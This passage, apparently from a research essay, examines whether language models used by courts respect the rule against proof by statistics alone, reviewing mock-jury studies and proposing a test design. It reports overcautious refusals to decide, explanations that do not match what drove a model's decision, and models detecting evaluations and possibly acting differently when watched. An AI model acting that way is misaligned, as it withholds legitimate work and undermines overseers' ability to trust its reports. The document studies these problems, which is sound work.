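The judges may have done better than their score suggests. They applied the cap in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unfair to a badly injured woman. Posner and Saran acknowledge that South Dakota's test may allow more than one answer. If so, some of the judges' apparent errors were legitimate uses of discretion.

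Neither experiment required a model to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a verdict, because the war crimes appeal came with an agreed statement of facts and the accident case came with another judge's findings. A model that follows a clear precedent might well follow an explicit instruction not to find anyone liable on statistics alone, but few courts have stated the rule that explicitly.

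The accident case also bears on standards of proof, which are more like South Dakota's test than Wyoming's rule because judges have to decide for themselves what counts as a reasonable doubt. GPT-5 treated South Dakota's test as if it had a single answer. If it did the same with preponderance of the evidence, it might find against every defendant whose liability was more than 50% probable, as the threshold view requires. Or it might refuse to find liability whenever the evidence was statistical, which would exclude some DNA matches that courts accept. Its perfect score does not rule out either approach.

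### Probably guilty, but acquitted

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide what happened in an invented sexual assault case, using an eight-page trial transcript that an earlier team had shown to human mock jurors. The transcript's 24 versions varied the defendant's race, his job (dentist or landscaper), the number of people accusing him (one or five) and the delay before the accuser reported the assault (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a total of 2,304 responses. The models' estimates of the probability of guilt averaged about 64%, compared with 59% for the human jurors. Yet the models convicted in only 21% of responses, while the human jurors had convicted in 49%.

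*Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a case with much less evidence. A masked man fires a shot into the floor during a failed shop robbery. Two days later, police stop the defendant in a routine traffic check and take his 9-mm handgun. A firearms examiner compares the gun with the bullet from the shop. Nothing else connects him with the robbery. GPT-4o gave a verdict and a probability 5,600 times, across seven versions of the examiner's conclusion. It convicted in 9.4% of its responses, while people in the original experiment convicted in 50.4% of theirs. The table shows five of the seven versions.

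| Examiner's conclusion | GPT-4o: guilty | People: guilty | GPT-4o: probability he fired | People: probability he fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0% | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| Gun cannot be excluded | 0.3% | 39% | 51% | 59% |
| Match, "more likely than not" the source | 10% | 60% | 61% | 70% |
| Match, without qualification | 12% | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| Match, in the US Justice Department's wording | 19% | 62% | 63% | 69% |

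In the Justice Department's wording, the examiner adds that he would not expect to find the same combination of marks from another source. GPT-4o convicted about twice as often with this wording as with "more likely than not", although its average probability estimates were almost equal for the two. Its individual estimates varied more with the Justice Department's wording, so more of them were high enough to support a conviction.

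The match is the only evidence of identity, so the case resembles a pure DNA cold hit. How much the match proves depends on how often examiners wrongly report one and on how many other guns could have fired the bullet. In half of the runs, GPT-4o first read part of a forensic science report by a presidential advisory council. According to the report, the only well-designed study of firearm comparison found that the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 46. If 1,000 guns of the right type could have fired the bullet, then at that rate about 22 of the 999 that did not fire it would also appear to match. The probability that the defendant's gun fired the bullet would be only about 4%.

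On those assumptions, GPT-4o's estimates of around 60% were far too high, and acquittal was correct simply because the evidence was weak. The case materials do not give the number of guns, so anyone judging the case has to assume a number or ignore the problem.

Whenever the examiner claimed a match, GPT-4o made more cautious judgments in runs that included the advisory report. This suggests that relevant scientific knowledge can make a model more sceptical of an expert. But the report may not explain the whole effect, because Pompedda and colleagues also told GPT-4o in those runs that it was an "expert juror". Cross-examination of the examiner also lowered GPT-4o's estimates of guilt. Both results concern the reliability of evidence, whereas the objection to convicting the prisoner in the yard remains even when the 99% figure is perfectly reliable.

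### Why were there so few convictions?

Sun and colleagues think their models applied a stricter standard of proof than people did. In some of the models' explanations, a not guilty verdict meant only that the prosecution had not met its burden, not that the defendant was innocent. This distinction is correct, and it is also needed in Mrs Brown's case.

The numbers give some idea of how strict the standard was. Suppose that the models convicted whenever their estimate exceeded a fixed threshold, and that the estimates followed a bell curve with the reported average of 63.65% and standard deviation of 12.34 points. The top 21% of a bell curve starts about 0.81 standard deviations above its average, so

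implied threshold ≈ 63.65 + 0.81 × 12.34 ≈ 74%

The same calculation gives about 78% for GPT-4o in the firearm case and about 60% for the people in the sexual assault case. These figures are rough because the real estimates did not follow a bell curve and the 74% combines three different models. Still, they suggest that the models' threshold for conviction was higher than that of human mock jurors, but lower than the 90 or 95% that scholars usually associate with reasonable doubt.

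A model may also convict rarely because it tends to avoid high probabilities. Claude's estimates in the sexual assault case averaged 62%, with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, while people's estimates had standard deviations of 22 to 32 points, depending on the version. If Claude almost never went above 70%, it would acquit nearly everyone under any serious criminal standard. Sun and colleagues report no significant overall difference between the models' verdicts, but in one of their analyses, Claude's odds of convicting a landscaper were about 1% of o1-preview's. When they showed Claude two versions of the trial and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty, it mostly refused to choose, which seems closer to general caution than to a view about proof.

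Not all models are cautious in every role, however. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos based on 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offences. The model consistently recommended prosecution over dropping the case or diverting the suspect from court, whatever the suspect's race, though the researchers had expected to find racial bias. It did so when there was hardly any evidence, when the police had clearly violated the constitution, and even when the prompt asked for a memo from the defence's point of view.

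A decision to prosecute requires less proof than a conviction, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is an older model than those in the jury experiments, so the results don't contradict each other. But they make it risky to generalise from a model's behaviour as a juror to the memos it would write for a court. The word "juror" may prompt a model to think about reasonable doubt, and a clerk who asks for a summary of the evidence will not normally use the word.

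Models may also be relying on how such cases usually end. In the war crimes study, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote instead of deciding the appeal. It predicted 18 votes for upholding the conviction in three of the four versions and 17 in the other, so the precedent made almost no difference. Posner and Saran suspect that it relied on the fact that appeal courts uphold most decisions, which is also a base rate, although it concerns verdicts rather than guilt.

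The same base rate may have influenced GPT-4o when it decided the appeal as a judge. It upheld many convictions even when precedent favoured reversal, but it disagreed with those convictions much more often when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. A model that recommends upholding a conviction because courts usually do so is relying on how often other convictions are upheld, even if its written reasons discuss only the case at hand.

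It is less clear what a guess would look like in a mock trial. A model could acquit because "not guilty" is the usual answer in exercises with thin evidence, or convict because most of the trials in its training text ended that way. Its explanations would not settle whether it had guessed. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner pointed out that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what led to its decision.

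### Past accusations and the typical offender

Some results from the jury experiments are closer to the problem of profile evidence. In the sexual assault case, the odds of conviction were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. With five accusers, the models also found the accuser more credible and rated the defendant as more likely to commit sexual assault in many different situations. When several people independently report similar assaults, each report does become more believable, so Sun and colleagues go too far in calling the models' response a logical fallacy that they share with people. Courts often exclude evidence of other offences out of concern that jurors will give it too much weight, not because it is always worthless. The models had the accuser's own testimony in every version, so the other accusations were never the only proof.

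The defendant's race had a smaller effect. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black ones, and people had shown a bias in the same direction. When asked how typical a sex offender the defendant was, the models gave white defendants slightly higher ratings, which Sun and colleagues think partly explains the difference in guilt estimates. If so, the models relied on a generalization about a group that was not in the file. But the correlation between race and that rating was only 0.07, and the models answered the question before judging guilt, so asking it could have affected their judgments.

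The dialect experiments found the opposite bias, but they only implied the defendant's race, whereas this transcript stated it. A court could therefore get opposite biases from the same kind of model, depending on whether the case file states the defendant's race or only implies it.

Newer models also respond to the defendant's background. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* describes an experiment in which 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and political leanings. The models made 432,000 decisions about 500 invented criminal cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. The facts of each case stayed the same while the defendant's background changed. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own and harsher towards others. Their assigned politics also strongly affected how severe their verdicts were.

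The mock trials mainly tested whether a defendant's statement to the jury changes the verdict. For most models, between 70 and 80% of verdicts stayed the same. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts more severe on average, perhaps because an emotional appeal can look like a sign of guilt. The average changes were small, at most about 0.6 points on a 15-point scale of severity. The trials don't test proof by statistics, since each case already contained evidence about what the defendant did. But they do show that a model's conviction rate depends on which juror it is playing, so anyone who reports the rate also has to report the juror.

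### The same evidence, a different answer

A model's estimate of guilt can depend on the order in which it reads the evidence. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated guilt from 1 to 10 after reading the passages in one order or the other. In some runs, they also rated guilt after the first passage.

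The order of the passages and a request for a preliminary rating both changed GPT-4o's final ratings. Both effects were weaker in GPT-5.2 but remained. The order also affected the Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people in the original experiment, who gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last. Bessis and colleagues tried to correct the models with prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification, but none of these reliably removed the effects.

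This could matter for a file that contains a fleet share. A model might give the percentage a different weight if it came before the witness statements than if it came last. When the probability is close to the standard of proof, the order could then decide the verdict without either party knowing.

Models also rate the strength of the same evidence differently. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10. The evidence came from scenarios about redacted confessions, in which a court edits one person's confession so that it does not openly name another defendant. They then asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 to answer as jurors with the same sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education as the participants.

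People's ratings differed from the group's average by 2.03 points. The average error was 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini and 3.36 for Claude. On average, Claude rated the evidence 2.34 points too low and Gemini rated it 0.81 points too high. In an earlier trial with older models, one of the invented jurors was Michael Scott, a character from the television series *The Office*.

"Too low" here means lower than people's ratings, and people may overrate confessions. Even so, the gap of about three points between Claude and Gemini affects how to interpret a low conviction rate. A model that gives little weight to confessions will acquit more defendants whatever standard of proof it applies. It might even treat a confession and a group frequency alike because it gives little weight to both, rather than because it accepts frequencies as proof.

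### The cases nobody has tried

All of these fact-finding experiments used criminal cases, and where the models gave probabilities, the averages were mostly around 60%. At that level, a criminal court should acquit both on the threshold view and on the view that it must not convict on statistics alone. The acquittals therefore cannot show which view a model follows. The two views lead to different verdicts only when the probability is high enough to meet the standard of proof, as with the 99% in the prison yard case or, in a civil case, Blue Bus's 80%.

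The experiments establish that some models treat the probability of guilt and the verdict as separate questions in criminal cases, and that the better ones apply a clear legal rule to agreed facts very consistently. A model would need both abilities to respect the rule against proof by statistics alone. But a model with both could still convict the prisoner, because a 99% probability of guilt satisfies a strict threshold and no precedent in the file requires it to acquit.

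The models tested are also getting old. GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023, and GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced the low conviction rates, date from 2024. The redacted-confession study, the GPT-5 study and the more recent half of the evidence-order experiment used models from 2025. Only the study of defendants' statements included models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did not always do better on the same task. GPT-5 followed the law more often than GPT-4o, and the order of the evidence affected GPT-5.2 less. But GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, also newer than GPT-4o, followed the law less often.

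## How could a test show whether a model respects the distinction?

A useful test needs cases that differ only in the kind of evidence, with a probability high enough for a verdict in each. Existing legal benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, don't appear to contain such cases. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) has 162 tasks, assembled with the help of legal professionals, and almost three-quarters of them involve interpreting contracts and other legal texts. The only task from evidence law is to identify hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Another task is to decide whether an excerpt from a court's opinion relies on statistical evidence. A model could get every excerpt right and still convict the prisoner in the yard, because recognising a statistical argument is easier than deciding whether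 it is enough. LegalBench also leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers might differ.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark of 1,414 true-or-false items, is closer to the work of a court assistant. In one of its four tasks, a model has to link the evidence in a new case to the claims it supports, but does not have to decide whether that evidence is sufficient. The benchmark also counts it as an error, which it calls adjudicative overreach, if a model makes a decision that belongs to the judge. A model that declines to say whether Blue Bus is liable may therefore be doing what a court wants, and a test should not count its refusal as a verdict for the company.

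The closest existing design is a Chinese one, *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which contains 11,478 pairs of criminal cases covering 261 charges. The two cases in a pair differ in one legally decisive fact, so the charge is established in only one of them. A second set has four versions of each case: the full facts, a shortened version that is still sufficient, a shortened version without the decisive facts, and a bare accusation. Wang and colleagues point out that this design measures whether the text supports the charge, not whether the evidence is credible or meets a standard of proof. It also does not compare group frequencies with testimony as evidence.

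### Two files with the same probability

The design below is a proposal. Nobody has run it, and all the results in its worked examples are invented.

The test starts with two versions of one case file. In the statistical version, Blue Bus runs 80% of the buses on the road, Red Bus runs the rest, and there is no other evidence of whose bus hit Mrs Brown. In the testimony version, each company runs half the buses, and a passer-by who names bus colours correctly 80% of the time says that the bus was blue. The split is even in this version because an 80% share would add to the testimony. Both versions should also state that the two companies' buses have accidents equally often per mile. Otherwise a model could reasonably doubt that an 80% share of the traffic means an 80% probability. The injury, the driver's negligence and the length of the file are the same in both versions.

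In a pair of criminal cases, too, the statistical and testimony versions should make guilt equally likely. If 99 of 100 prisoners attacked the guard, any one of them is 99% likely to be guilty before a witness testifies, and adding a reliable witness who names the defendant would raise that probability. The testimony version could instead say that one of two prisoners, each equally likely to be guilty before the testimony, attacked the guard, and that a witness who tells them apart correctly 99 times in 100 names the defendant.

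A third version of the bus file would help separate the kind of evidence from its wording. In this version, as in one of Wells's experiments, an examiner reports that tyre tracks from the accident match 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of Red Bus's. If the two companies have equal traffic, the probability that the bus was Blue Bus's is again 80%. Unlike the traffic share, the tracks come from the accident itself, so a model that rejects both equally often may be reacting to percentages of a fleet rather than to the lack of any connection with the accident.

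For each file, the researchers then ask how probable it is that a Blue Bus vehicle hit Mrs Brown, and whether she has proved that it did. For the main result, they should ask these questions in separate conversations, because in the study of Polish cases, asking GPT-4o for a preliminary rating of guilt changed its final rating. They could ask both questions, in either order, in a smaller set of conversations to match each verdict with the model's probability estimate. They should record refusals separately. They should also ask some models for a memo on whether the evidence is sufficient, which is a more realistic request than a verdict.

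The prompt should name the standard of proof without defining it. Defining preponderance as "more than 50% likely" amounts to an instruction to apply the threshold view, so a verdict against Blue Bus would show only that the model followed the instruction. The "actual belief" formula from *Sargent* would make a verdict for Blue Bus more likely. Both definitions are worth trying as variations, because a model whose verdicts depend heavily on which one it is given has no settled approach of its own.

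Finally, the test should vary the probability and the standard of proof. It could set the statistical shares and the witness reliability at 60%, 80%, 95% and 99%, and use both the civil and the criminal standard. A model that follows the threshold view will start to give adverse verdicts at the same probability for both kinds of evidence, while a model that follows the courts' rule will give them only for testimony. At 80% under the criminal standard, both models should acquit on either kind of evidence, so their verdicts would be the same, as in the mock trials.

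### Computing the verdict gap

Suppose researchers run each version of the civil file 200 times. The model finds Blue Bus liable in 30 runs of the statistical version (15%) and in 150 runs of the testimony version (75%). Then

verdict gap = 75% − 15% = 60 percentage points

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.04, or 4 points

95% interval ≈ 60 ± 1.96 × 4 ≈ 60 ± 8 points

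The interval is about 52 to 68 points, so chance variation between runs can't explain the gap. The gap is also about as large as the one Wells found in people.

This interval covers only repeated runs of one story. Two hundred more runs of the bus file would narrow it without showing how the model treats a different accident. A better test has many stories, with a gap for each. If 20 stories had gaps averaging 60 points with a standard deviation of 25, the interval for the average would be

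60 ± 2.09 × 25 ÷ √20 ≈ 60 ± 12 points

where 2.09 replaces 1.96 because there are only 20 stories. This wider interval is the one that matters to a court, since its next case will not be about Mrs Brown.

Researchers should report the two rates as well as the gap. A model with rates of 40% and 100% also has a gap of 60 points, but it would hold Blue Bus liable on its traffic share alone two times in five. A model with rates of 0% and 20% has a gap of only 20 points, yet it never breaks the rule; its fault is rarely accepting a fairly reliable witness.

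### When the stated probabilities differ

The verdict gap is little evidence that a model respects the distinction if the model thinks liability is more probable in one file than in the other. Suppose a model finds Blue Bus liable whenever it estimates the probability of liability at more than 70%. Its estimates average 54.5% for the traffic share and 80% for the witness, and both vary between runs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The threshold is then 1.03 standard deviations above the first average and 0.67 below the second. The model would find the company liable in about 15% of runs with the traffic share and 75% with the witness, the same rates as in the example above, even though it applies the same threshold to all evidence.

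The average probabilities for the two versions therefore have to agree within a margin that researchers set beforehand, perhaps five percentage points. If they don't, researchers can rewrite the files or compare only the conversations in which the model gave similar probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used the second method to compare two AI systems, keeping only pairs of answers within 0.10 of each other.

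Li and colleagues mainly examine whether a model's probabilities fit together at all. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to one. When they asked the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B to write down its probabilities for 480 such pairs, the sums differed from one by an average of 0.12. They also calculated probabilities from how strongly the model favoured "yes" or "no" as the first word of its answer. Those sums differed from one by an average of 0.29, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model favoured "no" for both the statement and its opposite.

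The bus test could include the same check by asking, in separate conversations, how likely it is that the bus belonged to Blue Bus and how likely it is that it did not. If a model answers 80% and 45%, which total more than 100%, its 80% is a poor basis for matching the files. The figure the model writes is more relevant to a court, since that is what a judge would read.

Many memos will contain no figure and call the claim "likely" or "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers. The models mostly came close to human averages, but they put "possible" at about 51%, while people put it at 37%. In a second test, each model chose a word for a given number and then, in a new conversation, gave a number for that word. The difference between the two numbers shows how much meaning is lost when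 the model uses words. Researchers could use the same procedure to check whether "possible" for the traffic share and "likely" for the witness reflect different probabilities in the memos.

Testers should convert whole sentences into numbers, not isolated words. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they already treated as true. Asking for an explanation made each model's numbers more consistent but increased the differences between models.

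### Frequencies that are not in the file

The matched files test what a model does with a statistic that a party has offered. Researchers need a separate test for frequencies that the model supplies from its training. In that test, the file contains no statistics, and the researchers change only which group the defendant belongs to.

For example, suppose a neighbour saw someone in a dark jacket by the back gate on the night of a burglary, and the defendant owns such a jacket. In one version he lives in a wealthy suburb, and in the other he lives on an estate known for crime. Other swaps could change his name, his dialect, or an old conviction that the file mentions only to explain why the police had his photograph. A test based on a civil case could move a bus accident from a city where the defendant company runs most of the buses to one where it runs few.

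*LLMs on Trial* (2025) made such changes by finding the sentences in real judicial documents that reveal a particular fact about a party and altering as little as possible. It put each alternative to the model in a separate query, so that the model could not compare them and notice what was being tested. According to *TriBench-Ko*, the resulting dataset has 177,100 case facts and 65 demographic and procedural labels, and 16 models showed widespread inconsistency and bias on it. *TriBench-Ko* pairs original decisions with copies that differ only in protected attributes such as gender or nationality. The model then judges whether a summary or a legal issue is correct, so the method also works for assistants that never give a verdict.

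The group-swap test needs more runs than the matched files because its effects are likely to be smaller. If a model convicts the man from the suburb in 22% of runs and the man from the estate in 31%, with 200 runs each, the difference is 9 points with a margin of error of about 9 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,650 runs of each version. Researchers should also swap something that can't matter, such as the case number, to measure how much the rates vary without a meaningful change.

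If the model's answers differ between the versions, it may think that people from the estate are more likely to be burglars, or it may judge both men equally likely to be guilty but be less lenient towards one of them. Asking for the probability of guilt helps to distinguish these explanations, because only the first should change that probability. Even a change in probability does not automatically break the courts' rule, which allows a base rate as a starting point. The clearest breach would be a conviction in a version without the neighbour and the jacket, where only the defendant's address connects him with the burglary.

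### Cases where statistics are enough

A model could pass every test case so far by rejecting any claim that depends on group statistics. The test therefore needs control cases in which statistics are proper proof. One could be an American prosecution based only on a DNA match, where the profile is found in one person in a trillion and relatives and laboratory error have been ruled out. Another could be a claim that an employer systematically underpaid women, supported by a sound analysis of its payroll. Courts accept both kinds of proof, as in the cases described earlier.

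The question about DNA has to cover whether the evidence is legally sufficient, not only which verdict the model would give, because a jury may acquit even when a DNA match can support a conviction.

Another control combines the 80% traffic share with a witness who is right 80% of the time. The correct probability is about 94%, so a model that stays at 80% is ignoring the base rate. The table shows the verdicts that three imaginary systems would give.

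| Evidence and standard | Applies a threshold | Follows the courts' rule | Rejects all group statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic share, 80%, civil | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Witness, 80%, civil | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Prison yard, 99%, criminal | Convict | Acquit | Acquit |
| Eyewitness, 99%, criminal | Convict | Convict | Convict |
| Eyewitness, 80%, criminal | Acquit | Acquit | Acquit |
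| Very rare DNA match alone, criminal | Sufficient | Sufficient | Insufficient |
| Payroll analysis, civil | Liable | Liable | Not liable |

The last two systems have the same verdict gap, and only the controls separate them.

Research on wrongful convictions by models shows why such controls are necessary. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, compared several ways of prompting models to decide criminal cases. With a plain prompt, the model convicted 30% of innocent defendants. Asking it to reason through three legal stages reduced this to 18%, but it then acquitted 78% of guilty defendants, so Jeong and Lee report both error rates.

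An average score could hide the same problem. A model that is right in 95% of the bus, witness and payroll cases but only 40% of the DNA cases would average 81%. To avoid this, *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes that AI systems in fields such as criminal justice be released only if they reach a minimum score on every measure as well as on average. A test of this distinction could set separate minimums for traffic-share cases, testimony and each type of control.

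### Taking the evidence away

A high rate of liability in the testimony version doesn't prove that the model relied on the testimony. The model might find against bus companies whenever a claimant is badly hurt. A version without the passer-by's testimony would reveal this, because Mrs Brown should lose when each company runs half the buses and no evidence identifies either one as responsible. Replacing the testimony with an irrelevant statement of the same length would prevent the model from using the length of the file as a clue.

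Small models often fail this kind of test. Wang and colleagues gave two of them, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, the versions that lacked decisive facts or contained only an accusation. In a set based on 70 cases, Qwen found the charge established in 85% of these versions. In a set based on 200 cases, Qwen did so in 63% and GLM in 84%. A court would probably use a much larger model, and the high rates may partly reflect training on Chinese judgments, most of which end in conviction.

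In fact-checking, models decided without proper evidence much less often. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 claims together with passages written about other claims. The correct response was usually to say that there was not enough information. A smaller model still decided 14% of the claims and a larger one 7%. One procedure, in which models with different roles debated and audited the evidence, rejected the claim that a year of being vegan saves 365 animals on the basis of a passage about a prank website called React 365. The filler in a test file should therefore include some irrelevant numbers.

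Between 63% and 81% of these unsupported decisions were correct, so the models may have learned the answers in training, or some passages may have been relevant by chance. Using an invented accident avoids the first problem, because the training data can't include who hit Mrs Brown.

Even when the proper evidence was present, the larger model declined to decide 151 of the 300 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models did not distinguish well between sufficient and insufficient evidence, and differed mainly in how readily they decided anything. A court assistant with the same weakness could get a low rate of liability on the traffic share just by being reluctant to decide, but it would then do badly on the testimony and the controls.

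### What could make the results misleading

The blue bus and the prison yard appear in hundreds of articles that are probably in models' training data, so a model may recognise the story and repeat the usual answer. Researchers call this problem contamination. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) describes an early example, in which GPT-4 solved most problems from a programming contest website that were published before its training data ended, but not newer ones.

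The main test should use new stories, such as a canoe swamped by a motorboat on a lake where one firm owns 80% of the boats. The famous cases could form a separate set. If a model refuses to hold the company liable in the textbook Blue Bus case but holds the boat firm liable, it has learned the example but not the rule. The test could also add a credible witness to the bus case, because a model repeating the textbook answer might still find for the company.

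If new stories all follow one pattern, a model can also pass the test by recognizing that pattern. After Wang and colleagues trained models further on their matched pairs, the models judged almost 99% of similar cases correctly. But in the differently constructed set, those models still found the charge established in 94 to 97% of the cases where the evidence was insufficient. Similarly, a model trained on rewritten cases convicted 83% of the defendants in Jeong and Lee's collection of real Korean acquittals. Several people should write the test files in different ways, and some files should stay unpublished so that developers can't train on them, even by accident.

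Small changes in wording can also alter the result. In one set of experiments, ChatGPT expressed political opinions when it had to choose from fixed options. Kapoor and colleagues report that when others repeated the work, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly declined to give an opinion. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a 24-point difference in a measure of how much models flatter users, depending on whether the prompt was a question. The order of the material matters too. The fact-checking study compared a single answer with the majority of five answers, each given with the passages in a different order. For 8% of claims, one method gave the correct verdict and the other did not.

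The test should therefore present every file in several wordings and orders, and run each one many times. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used 10,000 calls to each of three models on disputes that had reached real courts. It also notes that shortening a case to five paragraphs may have tilted it towards one side. To reduce this risk, lawyers who don't know the purpose of the test could check that the two versions of a file are equally persuasive on everything except whose bus it was. Researchers should also record the exact model version because, as *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* warns, updates may change the model's behaviour.

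Models may also realise that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this could make a model behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real depends on its actions. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation, and a model may notice without mentioning it.

It is unclear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others, but the researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. A short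 puzzle about a colour-blind widow is easy to recognise as a test, so researchers should compare a model's answers to it with its answers when the same facts appear in a long, ordinary case file.

A model's explanation can't replace any of these comparisons. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models judging a claim first listed the evidence for and against it, then often gave a one-sided verdict, although their instructions allowed them to call the evidence mixed. A model could likewise write in a memo that a traffic share is not enough for a verdict against Blue Bus and still recommend one. It could also cite a witness who made no difference to its recommendation, which a tester can check by removing the witness and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

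Asking a model whether it is sure also cannot show whether it respects the distinction. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a model 60 medical exam questions that depended on an image, once with the image and once with a blank one. The model noticed the blank image in 35 cases but gave a confident diagnosis in 29 of those. When the researchers asked it to reconsider, it changed 63% of its answers based on a real image and 52% of those based on a blank one. When they told it that three specialists disagreed, it changed almost all of both. How firmly the model held an answer therefore did not show whether the model had any evidence for it.

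Some cases have no agreed answer. Philosophers disagree about DNA matches, so the expected answer for the DNA control has to come from the law of a named jurisdiction. With a burglary record, Di Bello and colleagues disagree with other scholars even about whether it makes guilt more probable. Marking either answer wrong would test whether a model shares the researchers' opinion, so it would be better to publish the models' answers to such cases without scoring them.

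The bus case is also disputed in principle, since Krauss and Ross would sometimes allow a claimant like Mrs Brown to win. Setting the file in Massachusetts gives the question a legal answer, because that state's courts have said that favourable odds are not enough. The score then measures whether a model applies Massachusetts law. A model can argue for changing the law and still pass if it states the current law correctly.

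## Can training and system design make models respect it?

A developer whose model failed a test of this rule could retrain it, change its instructions or add checks to the system around it. No published study appears to have tried any of these with purely statistical evidence, so the available findings come from related tasks, mostly predicting criminal verdicts. Some common training methods could make the problem worse.

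### Rewarding accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model to forecast events with this reward, which is based on the Brier score:

reward = −(p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

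Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 accidents like Mrs Brown's. The files contain only Blue Bus's 80% fleet share, but the developer later learned that blue buses caused 80 of the accidents. A model that always answers 80% has an average reward of

−(0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = −0.16

Always answering 50% gives a reward of −0.25, and always answering 0% gives −0.8. The reward is highest at 80%, so the model learns in training to use the base rate, as a good forecaster should.

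Suppose the developer instead rewards verdicts, with one point for each verdict that matches what happened. A model that always finds Blue Bus liable earns 80 points, while a model that follows the courts' rule never finds it liable and earns 20. Training would therefore teach the model to break the rule, even though every file and score is accurate.

Rewarding only the forecast avoids this conflict, but it doesn't teach the model when a probability amounts to proof. In *FutureWorld* (2026), training on real events with forecasting rewards improved a model's predictions over eight days. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that in some set-ups, rewards based only on outcomes may encourage a model to answer with base rates. Rewarding a forecast for a single outcome can also lead the model to rationalise that outcome.

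Developers of legal models seldom know what really happened, so they usually train on past verdicts. A model could in principle learn the rule from cases in which courts refused statistical proof, but those cases are rare, and most criminal trials end in conviction. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of defendants in public prosecutions since 2010. A model that predicted conviction in every case would match more than 99.9% of those verdicts. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) removed one element of the crime from descriptions of Chinese cases. The models then assigned a somewhat higher probability to innocence, but mostly still predicted the same charge.

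### Telling the model the rule

The easiest remedy is an instruction. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, the simulated jurors had to answer "not-guilty" if the evidence did not support guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. That instruction might not protect the prisoner in the yard, because a model may think that 99% is beyond a reasonable doubt. A court could instead state the rule directly, for example by instructing the model not to recommend a finding against a defendant when only a group frequency connects him with the act.

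Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that defining a legal category helps models recognise it. Their models read Chinese criminal files and predicted whether prosecutors had gone ahead with the case or dropped it, and, if they had dropped it, whether the reason was insufficient evidence, a lack of criminal liability, or prosecutorial discretion. In a test on 100 cases, adding legal definitions of these decisions to the prompt made four of five models better at recognising insufficient evidence. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most such cases and is usually right when it gives that answer. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.72 to 0.80, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 0.70 to 0.66. Bessis and colleagues had less success with prompts that asked only for expertise or careful deliberation, so a specific rule may work better than a general request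 for care.

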